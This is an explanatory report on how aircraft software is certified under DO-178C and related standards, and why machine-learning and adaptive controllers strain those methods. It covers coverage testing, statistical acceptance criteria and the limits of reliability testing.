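# Developing and Testing Non-Deterministic Intelligent Software for Safety-Critical Aircraft

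## How aircraft software is normally built and tested, and where the method fails

Airborne software controls engines, moves flight surfaces, pumps fuel between tanks and warns pilots of danger, and a fault in it can kill people. Before an aircraft carries passengers, its maker must satisfy an aviation authority that the software is fit for its task. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both accept a method in which engineers write requirements for what the software must do, program only what the requirements call for, and test the program against the one correct answer for each input.

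Some newer software is built from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect the examples, and a training program adjusts a machine-learning model until its outputs match them. The kind of model most studied for aircraft is the artificial neural network, in which layers of simple units multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. Most proposals for aircraft use a frozen model, which is trained before release and does not change in operation. An adaptive system keeps changing its own parameters in flight. Other programs plan routes by random sampling, so two runs on the same problem can return different routes.

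Manufacturers want such software for tasks that are hard to write rules for, like finding a runway in a camera image. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) reviewed 70 papers on aerospace uses of machine learning. Most of the applications were in flight management, predictive maintenance and security, and they rated failure as hazardous for only three. They also reported that commercial aircraft had no AI components at the time, even in their entertainment systems.

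### From hazards to assurance levels

The FAA certifies a complete aircraft or engine, not software alone, because many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact in unforeseen ways (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The authority and the applicant first agree which regulations apply. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, the method it will use to show that the aircraft meets them. The central regulation for the systems of large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US code, which has a close European counterpart. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply with it, and applicants may propose others. Its predecessor, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), already set out the governing idea that the worse a failure's effects, the less probable it must be.

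Work begins with a hazard assessment of the whole aircraft. The industry follows ARP4761A, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, gave wrong results or acted when it should not. Rushby notes that the last two are often worse than losing the function. Engineers then place each failure condition in one of five severity classes. Rushby gives the usual probability targets for the three most serious classes.

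| Severity | Effect | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew may be unable to do its tasks properly | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Smaller loss of margin, more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or slight extra work | – | D |
| No safety effect | None | – | E |

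The figure of one in a billion comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions, and none of them should occur in the life of the fleet. The probability of each must therefore be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby also derives the figure from historical accident rates. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and a tenth of these were caused by system failures. Dividing the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour among the same 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each. Modern fleets are far larger and fly more, so the arithmetic no longer fits them well, but authorities have kept the figure as an aid to judgement.

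One small function can produce failures that range from harmless to catastrophic. Luettig and colleagues assessed an experimental system that recognises which lamp or other device someone has plugged into a socket on the aircraft's shared computers. Mistaking the colour of a light does not affect safety. Reporting a working light as broken is minor because it only brings maintenance forward, but reporting a broken emergency light as working is major. If the system mistakes some other device for a lamp and sends current through it, it may start a fire, which they class as catastrophic.

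A second SAE practice, ARP4754B, covers what designers do with these ratings. They add backups or monitors where a single failure would be too dangerous, write the system requirements, and divide them among software and hardware items. They also assign each function or item a design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously a team must develop it. An item's level is called the IDAL. The safety analysis stops here, and teams then follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware, both from the standards body RTCA. Both standards rest on the assumption that the requirements handed down to the item are correct.

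The level determines how much evidence is required. Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition that Rushby analyses, DAL A software had to meet 66 objectives, DAL B 65, DAL C 57 and DAL D 28. For some objectives, people independent of the developers had to do the work. DO-178C changed the counts somewhat but otherwise mostly expands on the older text.

### One requirement, from sentence to test

Suppose the system requirements include a cockpit warning that must sound when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and either the landing gear is not locked down or the flaps are not set for landing. The assessors might rate silent loss of this warning as major, which gives DAL C. The tests below go beyond DAL C, up to DAL A, to show every kind of coverage.

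System engineers first check the requirement itself. Is 500 feet early enough for the crew to act? What should happen if the height signal drops out? This step exists to catch a wrong or missing intention, which no later step will reliably find. The software team then writes high-level requirements, which state what the program does with each signal, and low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can code from them without asking anything further. Reviewers compare each layer with the one above, looking for omissions and misreadings. The code that results may be a single line:

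`warn = height < 500 and (gear_not_locked or flaps_not_set)`

Testers write their cases from the requirements, not the code. If a rule applies below 500 feet, they test 499, 500 and 501 feet, which catches the error of typing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Because the code treats every height under 500 feet alike, a few values can stand for thousands.

Meanwhile, the team must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This reveals functions that nobody built or tested, as well as code that no requirement calls for, perhaps a switch that a programmer added to silence the warning on the test bench and forgot to remove. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that such unrequired code counts against the applicant even when it works correctly.

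Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, then gives a check on the tests. It comes in grades. LDRA, which sells test tools, defines statement coverage as having run every executable statement at least once, and decision coverage as having taken every branch both ways. DO-178C calls for the former from DAL C upward and the latter from DAL B. DAL A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision here is a whole true-or-false expression, and its conditions are the simple parts that "and" and "or" join together. For MC/DC, in the definition that Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, takes from NASA, tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. Four tests do this for the landing warning:

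| Test | Below 500 ft | Gear not locked | Flaps not set | Warning due | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | Baseline |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | Height matters (compare test 1) |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | Gear matters (compare test 1) |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | Flaps matter (compare test 3) |

Testing every combination would take eight tests, and each added condition doubles that number. MC/DC often needs only one more test than there are conditions. It takes more work than decision coverage, but the extra work is worthwhile because it catches errors that decision coverage can miss. If the programmer wrote "and" where the requirement has "or", one test with all three conditions true and one with all three false would still pass, and they would satisfy decision coverage because the decision comes out true once and false once. Test 1 would fail,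 because the faulty code stays silent when only the gear is up.

Rushby identifies three purposes of MC/DC. It forces thorough testing. It also forces detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements have much the same branches. Finally, it exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach, which might run in circumstances nobody considered. The standard does not state these purposes, so an applicant who proposes a substitute for MC/DC may serve only the first purpose without noticing that the other two are missing.

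### Rigour in place of a failure probability

Safety targets for the aircraft are probabilities, but the objectives for its software include none. Engineers can use records of many similar hardware parts to estimate how often they wear out. A programming error, however, is in every copy of the software from the day of release and appears whenever an input triggers it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) therefore states that the statistical methods that work for the quality of physical devices do not apply to software. Measuring the failure rate directly is also impractical, because demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take too many hours of testing.

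Authorities therefore accept a level of rigour instead. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain in *AFE 87*, the report of an industry project on machine learning, that assessors judge the software's contribution to a hazard only qualitatively. This rests on the unstated assumption that the right DAL and the work it requires keep design errors from contributing at all.

It is odd that more evidence of correctness should count as evidence of rarer failure, and Rushby offers a way to connect them. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

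P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1. They then require enough random testing to show that the second factor, the probability that imperfect software fails, is typically below 10⁻³. Aircraft regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so they rely entirely on evidence that the software is unlikely to be imperfect. A higher DAL then means a better chance that the software has no dangerous flaw.

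The size of that chance is much less certain. Rushby does not believe that the probability of imperfection for DAL A software is near 10⁻⁹, as the safety record would imply if taken at face value. From the incidents on record, he puts the real failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He attributes part of that result to the heavy testing of whole aircraft, for which software teams claim no credit, which leaves a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. These estimates are rough, but they mean that some of the safety people attribute to the standard may come from elsewhere, including the experience and caution of the companies that apply it.

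He concluded from incident reports that essentially all the flight software failures he knew of came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. In 2011 he also wrote that nobody had attributed a passenger crash to software. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, which fits his view that the requirements are usually at fault. The conventional method is very good at making code match its requirements, but weaker at making the requirements right.

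### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Manufacturers and regulators set out the problem together. The AFE 87 project, run by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute at Texas A&M University, brought together engineers from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales with staff of the FAA and NASA. A year later, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE produced *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). It reviews how well the existing system, software and hardware standards suit machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's European Rotorcraft Forum paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns raised by the project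 and the committee.

Machine learning causes trouble when the trained model itself runs on the aircraft. If engineers use machine learning only to find good settings for an ordinary autopilot, they can write those settings into ordinary code as fixed values and verify the result as they always have. Redman and colleagues see little new safety concern in this use.

Suppose the cockpit warning must now sound when a camera shows a vehicle on the runway ahead, and a frozen neural network examines the picture. "Warn when the runway is occupied" is a good system requirement, but nobody can write the low-level requirements beneath it, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels make a fuel truck at dusk. Thousands of labelled pictures take their place, so the intended behaviour is now defined by the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues' first objection is that the behaviour emerges from training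 and not from "shall" statements.

The team loses the ability to review its specification. A reader can notice that a page of requirements never mentions snow, but could easily miss the same omission in a large collection of pictures. Even a careful reviewer may not see what the network responds to, because changes too slight for a person to notice can alter its output. Redman and colleagues conclude that, with the technology and practice of 2020, a training set was no adequate substitute for a specification. It may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system will meet. If Rushby is right that dangerous flaws mostly enter through the requirements, machine learning adds to the problem in the part of the method that was already the weakest.

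Traceability also fails. An engineer can print out every weight in the network, but no group of weights corresponds to "fuel truck". A requirement can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole, and there are no separate parts to trace back to requirements. This also removes the usual defence against unintended function. A reviewer of ordinary code can find the forgotten mute switch because it is a separate piece of code that traces to no requirement. If most of the training pictures of occupied runways happened to show rain, the network might respond partly to wet tarmac, but a reviewer could not find that error in any separate piece of the network.

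Structural coverage fails because a neural network achieves it too easily. The program that runs a network is a few loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Processing a single image runs all of this code. Some of the network's thousands of units produce negative sums and others positive ones, so even the branch inside the simple function takes both paths. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that one test case can give 100% coverage. A network with random weights would score just as well, because the code is the same and the weights determine the behaviour. Coverage therefore no longer serves any of the three purposes that Rushby found in MC/DC. It doesn't indicate thorough testing, push anyone to write detailed requirements, or identify parts of the network that serve no purpose.

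Testers also learn less from each test of a neural network. They could infer from a result at 400 feet how the conventional software would behave at 399 feet, because they could read the comparison in the code. They can't make that inference from one picture to a nearly identical one. Redman and colleagues warn that a network can react wrongly to a slight change in its input, and people cannot work through a large network by hand to rule that out.

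These problems also affect the safety assessment. Redman and colleagues cite automotive software research which holds that a trained model usually has some error rate even on its test data, and that engineers must assume it will sometimes fail. In Rushby's formula, this makes the first factor 1 or close to it, so the assessment depends on the second factor, which aircraft certification has never asked software teams to measure. Designers have also long relied on redundancy, running identical software on several independent computers. This protects against a failed computer if the software is correct, but if a network misreads an image, every copy will misread it.

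The old standards are still useful. DO-178C still applies to the loops that run the network, because those loops are software. But Redman and colleagues call the existing guidance necessary but insufficient, and Luettig and colleagues reviewed the safety, system, software and hardware standards and found that they do not apply directly to machine learning. A team could follow DO-178C faithfully and show that the aircraft computer multiplies by exactly the weights it received from training, without showing that the network can use those weights to recognise a fuel truck at dusk.

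## Establishing in what sense the software is non-deterministic

Engineers and regulators often call machine-learning software non-deterministic, but they use the word for several different problems, and a method that solves one may not help with another. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) is a study by Honeywell and NASA staff, published as FAA report TC-16/4, though it is not FAA policy. It first defined a deterministic system strictly, as one whose starting state and inputs fix every later state. No physical system quite meets this standard, because sensors and electronics always carry some noise. In practice, a system is called deterministic if the noise does not appreciably affect its behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues found the term so awkward that they dropped it and asked instead how well people could understand, predict and verify a system's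 behaviour.

A development team can do the same by asking what changes between one run and the next. There are at least five possible answers.

| What varies | Aircraft example | What repeating a test shows | Assurance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but nobody can read the answers to new inputs off the requirements | Frozen network that works out fuel quantity from tank sensors | The same answer every time | Tests on many independent inputs, with analysis of the gaps between them |
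| The model that training produces | The same fuel network, trained again from scratch | Each model agrees with itself, but two models may disagree | Verification of the exact model to be released, and control of its version |
| Arithmetic or timing | One flight-control network on a desktop computer and on the aircraft's computer | Small numerical differences, or results that arrive at different moments | Agreed tolerances and deadlines, checked on the aircraft's hardware |
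| Random choices during operation | Route planner, or language model that advises the crew | Different routes or advice, some of it possibly unsafe | Statistical tests over many runs, and a check on each output before use |
| The system's own parameters | Flight controls that adapt to a jammed tail surface | A different response as learning proceeds | Proven limits on the learning, with monitors and a fallback |

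### Frozen models

Fuel tanks have irregular shapes, and their sensor readings are not proportional to the amount of fuel, so engineers have no simple formula for calculating it. They conventionally run a detailed computer model of the fuel system and store the results in a large lookup table. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how Goodrich and Barron Associates instead used such results to train a neural network, then froze its weights. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table.

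The finished network gives the same fuel figure whenever it receives the same sensor readings, so repeating a test with the same readings would teach the developers nothing new. They were concerned about readings between the test points, where a network's output can be badly wrong even if it is correct at the points on either side. They therefore checked the network against data kept out of training, and used mathematical analysis to show that its output stayed within acceptable bounds between the test points.

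It is therefore wrong to call machine learning inherently non-deterministic if the word means unrepeatable. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, classes frozen models under "fixed and deterministic algorithms" but later calls for methods suited to "the stochastic nature of AI". The best reply to the second phrase is in the same document, which states that a trained model is just a mathematical function and that its implementation in software is entirely traditional.

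There is some basis for calling the software non-deterministic, since training involves chance, the finished model has an error rate, and nobody can work out its output for a new picture from the requirements. But once the network is frozen, it gives the same output whenever it is shown the same picture. An error rate of one in a thousand therefore means that it misreads one picture in a thousand every time, rather than any given picture once in a thousand attempts. Chance enters through the pictures the aircraft happens to encounter, so testers of a frozen model need to vary the pictures rather than repeat them.

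### Training, arithmetic and timing

Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It may stop where no small change reduces the error further, even though a very different set of weights would do better. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a network stuck at such a point can have a much larger error than the best one available. A second run from different starting weights may stop at a different point, so two networks with similar average accuracy can disagree about the same picture.

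Developers can reproduce a training run by reusing its random starting values. This helps anyone who later investigates a fault, but it does not show that the model is safe. The team needs to verify the particular model it will install, because results from an earlier run of the same training program apply to a different model. The FAA therefore expects a company that retrains a model after release to show that each new version is safe.

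A network with fixed weights can still produce slightly different results because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A network sums thousands of products, and a processor that works on many at once may add them in a different order from another processor. The difference is usually tiny, but it can switch a warning on or off when the network's score is very close to the threshold.

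*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes a related problem in moving a NASA flight controller from its design software to an aircraft. The engineers ran one set of inputs with known outputs through the design software, the program code on an ordinary computer, and the flight hardware. The flight hardware's result could never match exactly, because the controller calculated with 64-bit numbers and the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit ones, so the engineers compared it with the original within a tolerance.

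When several parts of a program run at once and share memory, they may read and write in a different order on each run, which can change the result. Wilkinson and colleagues would still treat such a program as deterministic if its designers have dealt with these conflicts. The exact timing of each operation then matters little, provided the whole calculation meets its deadline.

### Random choices during operation

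A route planner may scatter random points across a map and join those that are clear of terrain. If one route in a hundred passes too close to a radio mast, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and twenty tests still have an 82% chance of missing it. Repeating tests is therefore essential for this planner, unlike for a frozen network.

If the planner runs on the ground before a flight, someone can check its route before anyone acts on it. For planning in the air, Wilkinson and colleagues call for monitors that reject any plan that breaks a safety or operational constraint, and a fallback for when the planner finds no good plan.

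A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different advice. Advising the crew is one plausible use. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options while the pilot makes the decision. If a language model did that job, it might list a diversion airport on one run and omit it on the next. Its developers could remove the random draw by making the model always choose the most probable piece of text. The model would then be frozen in the ordinary sense, but a slight change in the wording of the question could still change the advice.

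### Learned and learning AI

The FAA mainly distinguishes between frozen models, which it calls learned AI, and adaptive systems, which it calls learning AI. The developer of learned AI can finish the safety work before release, and the authority can accept a definite version. The FAA treats learning AI separately because nobody can qualify each new version as it arises, so any assurance method would have to address the learning process itself. A system might learn from misleading data and become less safe than the version the authority examined. The FAA suggests that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

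The distinction between learned and adaptive AI does not separate deterministic software from non-deterministic software. A frozen language model that draws its words at random is learned AI, because its weights never change, but it is not deterministic. An adaptive system may follow a rule that involves no randomness. In that case, it would respond in the same way if testers restored its original weights and replayed exactly the same inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues note that nobody can predict its performance without that learning history.

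### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew learning networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, lists Boeing as the supplier of the conventional and research control software and the Institute for Scientific Research as the supplier of the adaptive network software. According to SpaceNews, an earlier version paired a pre-trained network with a part that learned online. One program estimated how the aircraft was responding, and the learning part stored the differences between those estimates and the pre-trained network's predictions. The second generation was "direct adaptive", which *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* defines as correcting the error in the aircraft's response without needing to know its cause.

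The project aimed to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Larson and colleagues describe how a reference model turned the pilot's stick and pedal movements into the motion that a healthy aircraft should produce. The controller worked backwards from that motion to the required positions of the control surfaces, and a conventional feedback loop corrected part of any error. The network then added its own correction:

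correction = WᵀB

B is a list of combinations of sensor readings and control commands, and W is the set of weights that adapted in flight. They changed at the rate

dW/dt = −G (ZB + L|Z|W)

Z is a learning signal calculated from the difference between the desired and actual motion. G sets how fast the weights change, and the term with L pulls large weights back towards zero. A Lyapunov proof, a standard way to show that a changing system cannot grow without limit, guaranteed bounds on both the weights and the tracking error.

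A mathematical limit may still allow more than the airframe or the pilot can tolerate. In one piloted simulation, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test, although they stayed much smaller than one and caused only slight disturbances when the network disengaged. The network also ran on a single processor with no backup. The engineers most feared a "hardover", a wrong command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

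Their first monitor switched back to the conventional control laws when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, heights, angles and accelerations. It reacted too late. In a test with a pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The team then built a "floating limiter", a window with upper and lower limits that slowly followed the network's command. The network could make rapid corrections back and forth within the window, but a command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the learning. If the command persisted for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverted to conventional control. With this limiter, the same failure peaked at about 2.3 g.

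The team also simulated a hardover at every half-second of its planned manoeuvres, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If the simulated loads exceeded 80% of the design limit, the team did not fly that test condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave lower loads. When the left tail surface was locked partway through a manoeuvre in flight, the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulation.

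This is good evidence that engineers can contain a wrong command from a learning controller. However, the conventional control laws could always take over, so nobody had to verify every set of weights the network might learn. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that adaptation may help most when damage or conditions differ greatly from anything the designers assumed, which is also when a safe backup may not exist. The case for safety might then rest entirely on analysis before the flight.

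### Why approval stalled

Wilkinson and colleagues tried to apply the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives to an example adaptive flight controller. A few test heights were enough for the landing warning in the previous section, but an adaptive controller's parameters can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range. The tester often cannot say what the correct output should be, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far. There was also no known way to group learned states that behave alike, and no counterpart to structural coverage to show how many of those states the tests had reached.

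They proposed to rely mainly on mathematical analysis rather than testing. Engineers would prove that the learning is stable and settles quickly enough, confine each parameter to a safe range, and prevent the controller from learning from noise. In flight, monitors would check the assumptions behind the proofs. In many designs the learning speed is a compromise, because a fast learner can make violent corrections and a slow one may respond too late. L1 adaptive control, one technique they discuss, separates speed from stability.

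They believed that the existing regulations could accommodate all this. But some of the necessary analysis tools did not exist, and the team ran out of resources before it had worked through all the DO-178C objectives. In 2016 adaptive control had military uses, including a Boeing guided bomb, but no commercial aircraft used controllers of this type. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA gave assurance methods for learning AI a lower priority and expected them to remain in early research for more than three years.

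### What current proposals admit

In the United States, the FAA encourages companies to start with learned AI in functions where failure would do little harm, and to agree the criteria for each project with the authority. It plans to issue its first guidance for low-criticality frozen neural networks, and it supports an industry standard for learned AI from the SAE G-34 committee. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward, would also count as learned AI if its developers froze it before release. The FAA discusses language models only as tools for engineering work such as testing software and tracing requirements, and warns that they can invent material. It offers no method for approving a language model as part of an aircraft.

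EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal allows supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without known answers. EASA left reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI (which includes language models) for later. The proposal also encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), so both authorities want to gain experience where mistakes do the least harm. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the public comments.

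EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow adaptive systems, because the learning can end before the aircraft flies. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention language models, but its September conference programme listed them as a research subject.

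## Setting acceptance criteria when no single output is the right one

A test of the conventional landing warning has one right answer. If the warning does not sound at 499 feet with the gear up, the software has failed. A network that detects vehicles on the runway will get some images wrong however well its developers train it, so a single error is not enough to reject it. The developers and the authority must agree on how often it may be wrong. An acceptance criterion might read: "In daylight, with visibility above 5 km, the system shall miss a vehicle on the runway on no more than one in 1,000 approaches where a vehicle is present, shown with 95% confidence."

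The opening words of that criterion give the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is meant to work. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state which properties and conditions it covers. Developers can lower the error rate by narrowing the ODD, but this is legitimate only if something keeps the system from operating in the conditions they removed.

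An average over the ODD can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose fog is inside the ODD and covers 2% of approaches, and the system misses one vehicle in 25 in fog but none in clear air. Its overall rate is 0.8 misses per 1,000 approaches, which meets the limit, although the system is a very poor lookout for a crew landing in fog. A good criterion therefore sets separate limits for the conditions where errors are most likely or most harmful.

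Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority publicly set an acceptable failure probability and an input domain before a statistical test gives a pass or fail result. This separates the judgement about acceptable harm from the measurement and prevents developers from relaxing the limit after seeing their results. The test they recommend is less convincing for very low limits. It makes small random changes to an input, fits a normal curve to the network's scores for wrong answers, and estimates the failure probability from that curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal curve. The rarest failures lie in the curve's far tail, where a poor fit distorts the estimate most.

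### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then

P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

The testers want to avoid accepting software whose failure rate is r or worse. Software that bad would pass a failure-free test of T hours with a probability of at most e^(−rT). To reach a confidence of C, they make the test long enough to bring this probability down to 1 − C, which gives

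T = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last about 3/r hours. The same rule works for landings. Showing that a system meets a limit of one miss in 1,000 approaches takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss.

If the plan allows one failure, the testers must add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none. They then solve e^(−rT)(1 + rT) = 0.05, which gives rT of about 4.74.

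| Limit per hour | Hours with no failure | Hours with one failure | Years for one copy, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 | 0.34 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 342,000 |

A hundred simulators running day and night could complete the 300,000 hours needed for 10⁻⁵ in about four months. No affordable number of simulators could complete three billion hours in a useful time.

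The team must choose between the two plans before it starts testing. If it aims for 300,000 hours without a failure, sees a failure, and then extends the test to 474,000 hours, it gives bad software a second chance to pass. Software that fails at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour would pass this combined procedure about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how Littlewood and Wright dealt with a failure after the fault had been repaired. They kept the failure in the record and assumed that the repair had not made the software more reliable, which is more cautious than restarting the test from zero. Before counting any results, they treated every possible failure probability as equally likely. On that basis, reaching a 95% chance that the software will handle the next 100 demands correctly takes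 about 1,900 successes if there have been no failures, and about 3,850 if there has been one.

The formula also assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as in service, that someone notices every failure, and that the test hours are independent. If 100 simulators replay the same landing approach to a frozen network, they provide no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers the case where assessors cannot rule out that test runs are correlated. Under its most cautious assumptions, confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate. This happens because a very long run of successes may partly be evidence that the tests resemble one another, and software that is slightly too unreliable could then produce the same record.

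In classical statistics, "95% confidence" that software meets a failure-rate limit means that software at the limit would have failed the test 95% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the software meets the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor must first state which failure rates were believable before the test. An acceptance criterion should therefore specify which kind of confidence it means.

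### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that the most critical aircraft software meets its required failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

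They then considered two ways to shorten the test. One is to run it faster than real time, which works for a system that receives one input a day. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, take ten or more inputs every second, and a computer built to keep up with them can't run much faster than that.

The other approach is to find faults, repair them and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six faults had cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

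Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined arguments from redundancy and from good engineering practice. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that combining all these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind alone, but often still falls short by several orders of magnitude. The dependability that can be shown varies with the system and the evidence available for it. Later writers often credited them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but they did not mean to set a fixed limit for all software.

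Since 1993, cheaper computing has made it possible to simulate very long tests, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011. The main doubt then is whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. If glare blinds the camera once in a million flight hours but the simulator never produces that glare, even a billion simulated hours will not test for that failure.

Engineers draw opposite conclusions from this. Littlewood and Strigini describe some who reject probabilities for design faults as a temptation to self-delusion, and others who defend certification without any figure by citing the impossibility of testing to 10⁻⁹. Industry guidance is also divided. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical software, but acknowledges that very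 low failure rates are hard to show this way. Aviation guidance offers no method for predicting reliability from measures of the development work, on the ground that nobody could have confidence in the results.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The argument applies well to machine learning in low-criticality functions, because a test programme can verify limits of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ and the traditional evidence from requirements and code is weak.

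### What earlier evidence can add

The main reply to the impossibility argument is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Rushby finds it very plausible that inspection and analysis could reduce the chance that a nuclear protection system's software is imperfect to one in ten. By his formula, testers aiming for 10⁻⁴ failures per demand would then only need to show that the software, if imperfect, fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per demand. At 95% confidence, this cuts the test from about 30,000 demands to about 3,000.

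This reply helps much less with a trained network, because the network is almost certain to be imperfect. The network's developers need earlier evidence about how often it fails.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to use such evidence without overstating it. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains, assessors can rarely justify a complete set of prior beliefs, but they may be able to defend a partial one, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. It can also account for failures during the test, which matters because AI systems do fail.

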